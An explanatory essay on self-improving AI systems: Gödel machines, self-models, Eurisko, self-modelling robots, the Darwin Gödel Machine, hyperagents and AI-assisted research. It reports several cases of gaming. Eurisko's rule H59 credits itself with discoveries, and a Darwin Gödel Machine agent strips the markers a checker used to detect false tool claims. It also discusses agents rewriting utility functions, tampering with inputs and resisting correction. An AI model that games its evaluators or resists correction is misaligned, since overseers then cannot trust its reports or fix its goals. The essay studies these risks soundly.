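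"Globally optimal" also doesn't mean that the machine ends up with the best possible program, because it ignores any improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber notes that one can construct environments in which it could never prove a target theorem. A rewrite that would act on its own future proofs raises the same problem of trust as any other successor. But the machine only has to prove which utility is larger, and this may be easy if a change would double the speed of part of the proof searcher and take almost no time to make.

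The search is very slow. In phase i, the machine tries every proof technique w whose initial probability P(w) is at least 2⁻ⁱ, and runs it for up to 2ⁱP(w) steps. If there are 16 possible instructions, a technique of five instructions has a probability of 1/16⁵, or about one in a million. If that technique needs 1,024 steps to produce a proof, it will succeed by phase 30, after the search has run for at most about two billion steps in total. With a technique of 25 instructions that needs the same number of steps, the search might take about 10³³ steps. Schmidhuber calls the method optimal because this delay is a constant factor for any given technique, however hard the problems become. Yampolskiy judges such brute-force searches infeasible in practice.

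A Gödel machine uses its self-model almost entirely for prediction. It eventually tries every proof technique, so it doesn't have to look for weaknesses. It relies on a proof that a rewrite will be an improvement, so it has no separate step for checking the rewrite afterwards.

#### A self-model the agent learns

The designer has to write the Gödel machine's self-model, but an agent could learn one. *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* describes an agent that adds the values it computed in the past to its record of actions and observations. If h′ is this longer record, the agent looks for the program

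q = argmax P(h′ | q) ρ(q),

where P(h′ | q) is how likely q makes the record and ρ(q) is how likely q was beforehand. A program that accounts for the whole record has to include some way of calculating the agent's values, so in learning about the world the agent also learns a model of how it evaluates things.

If the delivery program kept such a record and overrated plans for wet evenings, the model would learn to predict those excessive ratings. But the program could find out that they were too high only from late deliveries.

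### Judging changes by present goals

A Gödel machine may rewrite its own utility function, but u in the target theorem is its current function, so it judges even a change of goals by its present goals. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines why this matters by comparing three kinds of agent.

Suppose the delivery program gets a utility of 1 for each day when every parcel arrives on time and 0 otherwise, and that it values each day 0.9 times as much as the day before. It expects to succeed on 80 per cent of days, so its future is worth 0.8 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 8. It could instead rewrite its utility function to give 1 every day, whatever happens. It would then have no reason to deliver anything, and would succeed on perhaps 10 per cent of days.

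- A "hedonistic" agent values each future day by the utility function it will have by then. The rewrite makes its future worth 10, the highest possible value, so it makes the change.
- An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now. It calculates a value of 8 with or without the rewrite, so it may do either.
- A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and predicts how the rewritten program would act. The rewrite would reduce the value of its future from 8 to 1, so it refuses.

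The ignorant agent judges changes to itself by the right standard but may still ruin itself, because it is wrong about its future behaviour. An agent that can change itself therefore needs both a fixed standard and an accurate self-model. Even a realistic agent, which has both, might tamper with its inputs, for example by setting back the clock that records arrivals. It would also have a reason to resist correction if its designers had given it the wrong goals.

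Everitt and colleagues assume perfect rationality. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the option to self-modify, which is harmless to a perfectly rational agent, may harm a bounded one. A perfectly rational agent never chooses a bad rewrite, but a bounded agent can, and its errors could accumulate. Suppose a bounded agent has a 1 per cent chance of choosing a bad rewrite, and each round of rewriting makes a bad choice a tenth more likely in the next. After 25 rounds, the chance is about 11 per cent.

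### The introspection threshold

Von Neumann thought that self-reproducing machines had to exceed a critical size to build others at least as complex as themselves, and that smaller machines could build only simpler ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improvement has a similar threshold, which a system crosses when it can simulate its own operation well enough to find and correct its faults. They call this ability introspection, but it is closer to having a runnable self-model, because it mainly lets the program predict how it would behave.

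They use Kleene's theorem to construct a program, e, that obtains its own code and then does the following:

1. It simulates that code for at most T steps and records what happens. Call this f_T(e).
2. An evaluator, V, judges the record.
3. A modifier, M, uses the verdict and the code to write a new program, e′ = M(V(f_T(e))).
4. The new program runs, and can do the same to itself.

M can be any method of making changes, from random mutation to a search for proofs. The program can even replace the central code that carries out these steps. Overwriting an instruction while executing it would probably cause a crash, so the program first stores the new central code as data, then changes a pointer so that the next version starts there, and finally overwrites the old code.

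Zhang and colleagues prove several theorems about such programs, but the threshold itself is a conjecture.

| Claim | Status | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Some finite series of changes leads from the program to any other source code. | Theorem | The evaluator accepts every change. |
| A program that can make any chosen edit to itself must contain a description of itself and something that interprets the description. | Theorem | The program is finite, gets no copy of its code from outside, and works out each edit itself. |
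| No evaluator can always decide whether a new version is an improvement. | Theorem, from Rice's theorem | Some programs meet the objective and others don't. |
| With a suitable evaluator and modifier, the program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine. | Theorem | Both use the same axioms and utility function. |
| A system can keep modifying itself recursively only if it starts with this architecture. | Conjecture | It applies within their formal model and doesn't guarantee better performance. |
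| Systems below a critical level of self-modelling degrade or level off, and those above it keep improving. | Informal conjecture | Nobody has a measure of where the level is. |

The first theorem describes what the program could become, without showing how likely any outcome is. In the proof, the program runs through every possible string until it reaches the one it needs, which would take it through a huge number of useless versions. Zhang and colleagues infer that no safety rule in the program's own code is completely secure, since some series of changes would remove it. A real evaluator might never allow that series, but a modified evaluator might, so they argue for storing such rules where the program can't overwrite them.

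The second theorem comes closest to supporting the threshold, but the result depends heavily on its definitions. A program that can make any edit can also make the empty edit, which means writing out its entire code unchanged. A finite program with no outside help can do that only from a shorter description of its code, as a quine does.

This argument doesn't seem to show that the program must simulate or evaluate itself. A quine could take an instruction such as "replace line 12" and print its own code with that line replaced, without running a simulation. Zhang and colleagues include a simulator in their definition of the required architecture, but the proof establishes only the need for a description and an interpreter, which is weaker than what the conjecture requires.

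The condition about outside help also excludes the usual way of giving a program access to its own code, which is to let it open a file. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a program isn't autonomous, because it depends on its surroundings. That may be true, but the dependence need not limit how much the program can improve itself.

They also argue that a language model could have only an approximate description of itself, because its weights are numbers rather than symbols and small errors would build up each time it copied them. But a computer stores each weight as a fixed number of bits, which it can copy as exactly as a line of code. Working out what the weights do is much harder for the model than copying them.

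Even a perfect self-model might not sustain improvement. Yampolskiy describes an argument by the philosopher David Chalmers that a machine that can design a slightly better one could start a series leading to superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that each increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design the next machine. If each gain were half the one before, starting at 10 per cent, the total gain would never exceed about 21 per cent, however well each machine understood itself. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models can lose variety and get worse, and a perfect self-model wouldn't prevent this either.

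### Whether improvement requires a self-model

Evolution is the clearest case of improvement without a self-model. Yudkowsky describes it as designing and testing with zero intelligence. Mutations happen at random, the environment tests the results, and nothing in the process represents what a gene is for. An organism's DNA contains a description of it, much like the blueprint in von Neumann's machine, but its cells copy that description and build from it without simulating the organism or predicting what a mutation will do.

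Zhang and colleagues treat evolution in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They explain, when discussing von Neumann, how random, inherited changes to a blueprint could produce more sophisticated machines, but when defending their theorem they place blind mutation below the threshold, where change leads to degeneration. Mutation alone usually does damage, but selection can preserve the rare improvements, as the history of life shows.

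A defender of the threshold could reply that evolution improves itself only weakly, since mutation and selection work much as they always have. This is mostly right, though evolution has produced organisms whose genes make useful variation more likely, which Baum took as a sign that evolution can improve how it works. But if "recursive" means that the improver must come to understand itself, the claim that recursive self-improvement requires self-understanding becomes true by definition.

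Working without understanding does limit evolution severely, because it has great difficulty making changes that are useful only together. Yudkowsky's example is the genetic code, which uses 64 three-letter "words" to specify 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Some of the spare words could specify new amino acids, but changing the meaning of one word would alter proteins throughout the body unless millions of other changes happened at the same time. A designer who understood the system could plan all of these changes in advance.

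Similarly, a program that changes its code at random and keeps whatever scores best on an outside test doesn't strictly need a self-model, but some improvements may be out of reach without one. If one random edit in 10,000 improves the delivery program and each test takes a minute, the program will find an improvement about once a week. With a self-model that let it choose edits of which one in 100 helped, it would find one about every 100 minutes. If an improvement requires two particular edits that are useless alone, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of being right, random search would take about 190 years on average. A self-model that raised each chance to one in 100 would reduce this to about a week.

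A table of a program's test scores could count as a self-model, since it represents how good each version is. Counting it makes the claim that self-improvement requires a self-model easier to defend, but a score doesn't explain why a version fails or indicate what to change. Baum's auctioneer has the same kind of limited information about the bids. Sometimes even the table is unnecessary. In natural selection, unsuccessful organisms leave fewer descendants, and no organism has to know its score.

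A program that keeps whatever scores best on an outside test will improve only in ways the test can detect, and someone has to write a harder test once the program passes the old one. The argument for a self-model is strongest where no good test exists or a single failure would be disastrous, because the program then has to predict what a change will do before making it.

Even then, the system that makes the prediction doesn't have to be the one that changes. Suppose two identical programs, A and B, take turns. A studies a copy of B, rewrites it, tests the new version and puts it in B's place. The improved B then does the same for A. Each program becomes better at improving the other, so the improvement is recursive, but neither has to model itself. In some respects this is easier than self-modification. A can stop the copy of B at any point and read its entire memory, whereas a Gödel machine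 can't read a value that changes as it reads.

Zhang and colleagues could count the pair as one system, whose model of itself consists of A's model of B and B's model of A. Yampolskiy raises the related problem that it isn't clear what "self" refers to if a system replaces most of its code. He suggests thinking of such a system as trying to create a different and better one. He also describes indirect forms of recursive improvement, in which several AI systems, or people and AI systems together, improve the next version. Engineers have improved AI systems for decades, although the systems had little or no self-knowledge. Choosing changes without trying them all requires a good model of the system being changed, but that model can belong to a person or another system.

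## Self-evaluation in systems that improve themselves

Since the early 1980s, researchers have built systems that improve themselves. These systems differ widely in how much information they have about themselves, but each needs a way to test whether a change has helped. For this, most rely on something outside themselves, such as a simulated battle, a tilt sensor or a set of programming problems.

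### The Eurisko rule that took undeserved credit

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko looked for new ideas in fields such as mathematics, circuit design and war games, and for better rules of thumb to find such ideas. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored its rules in the same format as its other concepts, so its rules could act on other rules. Each rule had a worth between 0 and 1,000 that reflected how useful it had been.

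One of the first rules that Eurisko invented, H59, soon reached nearly the highest possible worth, and at first Lenat couldn't see why. He monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This was hard to prevent, because the rules could also change any safeguard he wrote. He eventually added a small layer of code that the rest of Eurisko couldn't modify.

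Eurisko favoured rules with high worth, so a rule could succeed by raising its own worth, whether or not it discovered anything. H59 did this without any motive to look good. The program's estimate of its own reliability was wrong because its rules could edit the evidence behind that estimate.

In other ways Eurisko monitored itself well. It recorded how long its functions usually took, which helped it detect possible infinite loops. It once changed "and" to "or" in the test for whether a certain rule might be relevant. The new version of the rule passed the test much more often but was never actually relevant, so Eurisko deleted it and wrote new rules against similar changes. But Eurisko had descriptions of only about half of its own functions, and its changes to its control code always caused bugs.

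Eurisko's best-known success was winning a 1981 tournament for a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. The program ran simulated battles, looked for differences between the winning and losing fleets, and turned those differences into design rules. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules, and Eurisko won again in 1982 with a very different fleet.

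H59's trick couldn't affect how Eurisko's designs performed in battle, but the program found weaknesses in the simulation instead. Under the rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko therefore designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat also checked the program's work about every 12 hours of running time, deleting rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for winning.

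### Robots that work out their own shape

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described a four-legged robot in 2006 that had to find out what its own body was like. It had eight motorised joints and two sensors that measured how far its body tilted. It knew what commands it had sent to its motors, but not how its parts fitted together. It worked as follows:

1. It made a random movement and recorded the tilt.
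2. It searched for 15 models of its body that could explain the readings so far.
3. It simulated possible movements on all the models and chose the one whose result they disagreed about most.
4. It made that movement and used the new reading to improve the models.

The robot repeated the last three steps until it had made 16 movements, then used the most accurate model to plan a way of walking. The third step matters because a movement can't help the robot choose between models that all predict the same result.

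In 30 trials, the robot found the correct arrangement of its parts 13 times. Two versions that chose their movements at random succeeded 7 and 8 times. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, leaving it 9.7 centimetres long. The robot started modelling again, and its estimates of the leg's new length were wrong by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 for the random versions. It used a corrected model to plan a different gait and could move forward again.

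The self-model greatly reduced the physical testing the robot needed. Robots that recover from damage by trial and error may need hundreds or thousands of physical tests. This robot needed 16 movements, though it also ran about 250,000 simulations. It could also roughly estimate how reliable its models were, because they tended to be more accurate when they agreed with one another. The task after the damage was made easier because the robot started from the best model from the first 30 trials and could change only the sizes of its limbs in the model, not how they were connected.

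None of this required introspection, since an engineer with the same commands and tilt readings could have built the same models. The robot's advantage was that it could choose its next movement to test those models.

Later robots learn their self-models from camera images. *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation* (2022) describes a legged robot that compares the movement its self-model predicts with the movement it infers from its camera. After the researchers gave it a damaged hind leg, it retrained the self-model until the two movements matched. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blurred or noisy images and cluttered backgrounds seriously disrupt such methods. According to *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle larger changes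 than methods that adjust a robot's control without modelling its body.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A robot can test its self-model by moving, but a program that changes its code needs a set of tasks to test the new version on. The original Gödel machine would instead prove that each change was worthwhile. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with tests of programming ability. Their system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program through which a language model can run commands and edit files. It then repeats these steps:

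1. It chooses a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own attempts at the test problems, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. This produces a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts 10 problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts more, and the most promising agents get the longest tests.
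4. Every new agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The researchers ran the system for 80 rounds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects. The best agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned, for example, to replace specific text in a file instead of rewriting the whole file. They had also learned to try a problem several times and have a language model pick the best solution.

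In a comparison run, the original agent made every change to the other agents, and progress slowed much sooner. This is some evidence that the self-improving agents became better at improving agents as well as at solving the test problems. The archive also helped, because the best agent on SWE-bench had ancestors that scored worse than their own parents. A system that kept only agents that outscored their parents would have discarded those ancestors.

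The parent can read its own code and the records of its failures, so it has a fairly detailed self-model. But it can't change the language model inside it, and it doesn't examine that model's internal states. An engineer with the same files could diagnose its weaknesses in the same way. The test scores, not the parent's opinion of its work, show whether a change has helped.

#### How good the tests were

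Test scores can also be misleading. The best agent scored 38 per cent on the 50 Polyglot problems that the system used during its run, but 30.7 per cent on the full test. The starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both, so the 50 problems were probably not much easier. Choosing the highest scorer out of many favours lucky agents. With 50 problems, an agent that can solve 31 per cent will often score six or seven points too high or too low by chance.

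SWE-bench Verified has a more serious flaw, since some of its tests reject correct solutions. *Darwin Gödel Machine* assumes that all the benchmark's problems are solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) describes. At least 59.4 per cent of them had such tests, which is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the whole set. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

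These flaws make the scores less meaningful, but they probably don't explain the improvement. The first and last agents used the same language model, so both could draw on whatever it had memorised. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's score, although Polyglot wasn't used in that run. When the researchers replaced the language model with a newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent scored 59.5 per cent on SWE-bench and the starting agent 19.0 per cent.

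In a separate experiment, Jenny Zhang and colleagues used the system to reduce how often agents falsely claimed to have used a tool, such as a testing program. The scoring program detected false claims by looking for certain markers in the agents' output, and one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers. Like H59, it had corrupted the evidence for its own reliability. An outside test prevents this only if the agent can't alter what the test measures.

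### Judging an agent by its descendants

Even an accurate score doesn't show how much further an agent can improve. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, point out that earlier systems assume that the best programmers will also produce the best successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* finds that this is often not so, and instead judges an agent by its clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The estimate is

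value of agent a = problems solved by a's clade / problems attempted by a's clade.

Suppose two agents and their offspring each attempt 100 problems. Agent A solves 50, and its two offspring solve 40 and 42. Agent B solves 45, and its two offspring solve 55 and 59. A's clade (A and its offspring) has solved 44 per cent of its problems and B's has solved 53 per cent, so B looks like the better parent.

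A clade that has attempted few problems may have been lucky or unlucky. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that the machine uses Thompson sampling to allow for this. For each clade, it draws a random number from a range of plausible success rates, and it expands the clade with the highest number. If one clade has solved 30 out of 50 problems and another 3 out of 5, the second has a much wider range, so it will sometimes get the highest number and be expanded.

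Under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of every clade could do as well as a Gödel machine. But that value depends on descendants that don't exist yet, so an actual agent has to estimate it from those that do. Similarly, a cattle breeder can judge a bull by its calves without understanding its genes.

### Rewriting the improvement procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change everything that affects its progress. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Hyperagents* that a fixed procedure turns each agent's code and test results into an instruction for the next change. The system also depends on its agents' skills carrying over to self-modification. Getting better at programming problems should make an agent better at reprogramming itself, but getting better at writing poetry would not.

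A hyperagent is a single program with one part that does the task and another that can modify the whole program, including itself. Hyperagents improved about as much as the earlier Darwin Gödel Machine on Polyglot, but did considerably better at reviewing research papers and designing rewards for training robots.

The researchers also tested whether the improvement procedure itself had improved. They had hyperagents developed on paper reviewing and robotics produce agents for a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. These hyperagents produced better agents than the original procedure did, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part that makes modifications rather than the part that does the task.

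Some of the hyperagents' improvements gave them better self-models. They added lasting memory and ways of tracking how earlier versions had performed, without people having to build these features in. But in the main experiments, people still chose the tests and fixed the rule for selecting parents, and the language models didn't change. Jenny Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown self-accelerating improvement.

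Other systems change different parts of the process. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) describes Dream-RSI, which improves its strategy for exploring new ideas by replaying simulations based on its past discoveries, but leaves its coding agent unchanged. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which modifies its own tools while working on a problem. According to Jiang Zhang and colleagues, the Red Queen Gödel Machine also lets its evaluators evolve, but only in limited periods, so that the agents aren't judged by constantly changing standards.

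Tennison Liu and Mihaela van der Schaar argue in *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning* (2025) that an agent should be able to assess what it can do, decide what to learn and how, and judge whether its way of learning is working. They found that existing agents mostly rely on fixed procedures designed by people to do these things. Those procedures may no longer suit an agent that moves to a new kind of task or becomes more capable than its designers expected.

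Hyperagents support part of this argument, since changing the improvement procedure helped most where the fixed procedure was poorly suited to the task. But they relied on outside scores to learn which changes were useful. An agent may benefit from choosing how it learns and still judge its own performance poorly.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether language models can correct their own reasoning in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2024). They had models answer questions, review their answers and try again, without telling them whether they had been right. GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 to 91.5 per cent after one review and to 89.0 after two. Its score rose to 97.5 per cent when the experimenters asked it to reconsider only its wrong answers, but this meant it had no chance to change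 a correct answer to a wrong one.

A model that is usually right must judge its answers very accurately to benefit from reviewing all of them. If it answers 191 out of 200 questions correctly and then changes 5 per cent of those answers to wrong ones, it loses about 10 correct answers. Its score would fall even if it also corrected all 9 of its mistakes.

Jiang Zhang and colleagues also report that repeated self-criticism usually stops helping after a few rounds, that models often fail to correct an error even when shown where it is, and that faulty reflection can strengthen a false belief.

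Newer reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, are better at correcting themselves. During the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero in 2025, its score on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, and it began to go back over its steps and try other methods. Such a model gets no outside feedback while it is answering. But in training, a program could check R1-Zero's final answers and correct ones were rewarded, so outside feedback had taught it when to recheck its work.

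Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how well models correct the same error in their own output and in a user's message. Fourteen models without reasoning training had an average "blind spot" of 64.5 per cent, which means they often missed errors in their own output that they could correct in someone else's. This pattern is the opposite of privileged access. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so the models evidently had much of the ability they needed but didn't use it.

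Reasoning models still correct themselves mostly by checking the text they have written. When a model finds a mistake in its third line of algebra, it is using information available to anyone who reads that line. Checking its work this way makes the model better at evaluating its answers, but it doesn't show that the model can introspect.

### Why false acceptances matter so much

An agent that judges changes to its own code faces a harder version of the same problem, because most proposed changes don't help. If one in ten helps, and the agent accepts 80 per cent of the helpful changes and 20 per cent of the rest, then out of 1,000 proposals it accepts 80 helpful changes and 180 others. Only 31 per cent of the changes it makes are improvements. The table shows how this percentage varies with the agent's accuracy and the share of proposals that help.

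| Proposals that help | Helpful changes accepted | Other changes accepted | Share of accepted changes that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 20% | 31% |
| 1 in 10 | 100% | 20% | 36% |
| 1 in 10 | 80% | 2% | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 2% | 29% |

Recognising every helpful change would barely improve the share of accepted changes that help, but cutting false acceptances to 2 per cent raises it to 82 per cent. If each helpful change accepted adds 1 point and each other accepted change subtracts half a point, the original judge loses 10 points over the 1,000 proposals and the stricter one gains 71. The last row shows that even the stricter judge may not be good enough once the easy improvements have run out and only one proposal in 100 helps.

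The danger is greater if the agent can also change its own evaluator. Tětek and colleagues showed that the option to self-modify can harm a bounded agent, and they compared four kinds of flaw. In their model, the harm doesn't grow over time if the agent has slightly wrong goals, an inaccurate model of its environment or the wrong way of valuing the future. But it can grow exponentially if the agent sometimes fails to choose the best action.

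Suppose the stricter judge starts with a false acceptance rate of 2 per cent, and the bad changes it lets through raise that rate by half in each round. After six rounds the rate is about 23 per cent, and the share of accepted changes that help has fallen from 82 to 28 per cent. If the agent couldn't modify the judge, the share would stay at 82 per cent as long as one proposal in ten helped. This is a good reason to protect the evaluator, as Lenat did after he discovered H59. But a fixed evaluator can't adapt when improvements become rarer or harder to recognise.

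### AI systems that do AI research

AI companies use their models to help build the next ones, so self-improvement now also takes place across whole organisations. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. It also said that code review had become a bottleneck because the models produced changes faster than people could check them.

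In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, though people still supervised this work. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so a model that overrated its own contribution would have inflated the figure.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully.

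These figures don't yet show a self-sustaining loop. If the 26 per cent of Anthropic's work that Claude leads took no time at all, and the rest took as long as before, all the work together would go only about 1.35 times as fast. Claude's share has risen quickly, though, and the calculation leaves out any help Claude gives with the rest.

Judging research may be harder to automate than doing it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they suggest that an agent can carry out experiments competently and still be unable to tell whether the results are good enough.

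Little of this progress seems to rely on introspection. Eurisko had records of its rules, the robots had sensor readings, and the coding agents have their source code and test logs. An outsider could use all of these. None of the coding agents reads the internal states of its language model to decide what to change, though doing so might help. A log can show that an agent edited the wrong file, but if the agent could also report what in its processing led it to choose that file, it would have a better idea of what to fix. *Darwin Gödel Machine* and *Hyperagents* don't test whether that would speed up improvement.
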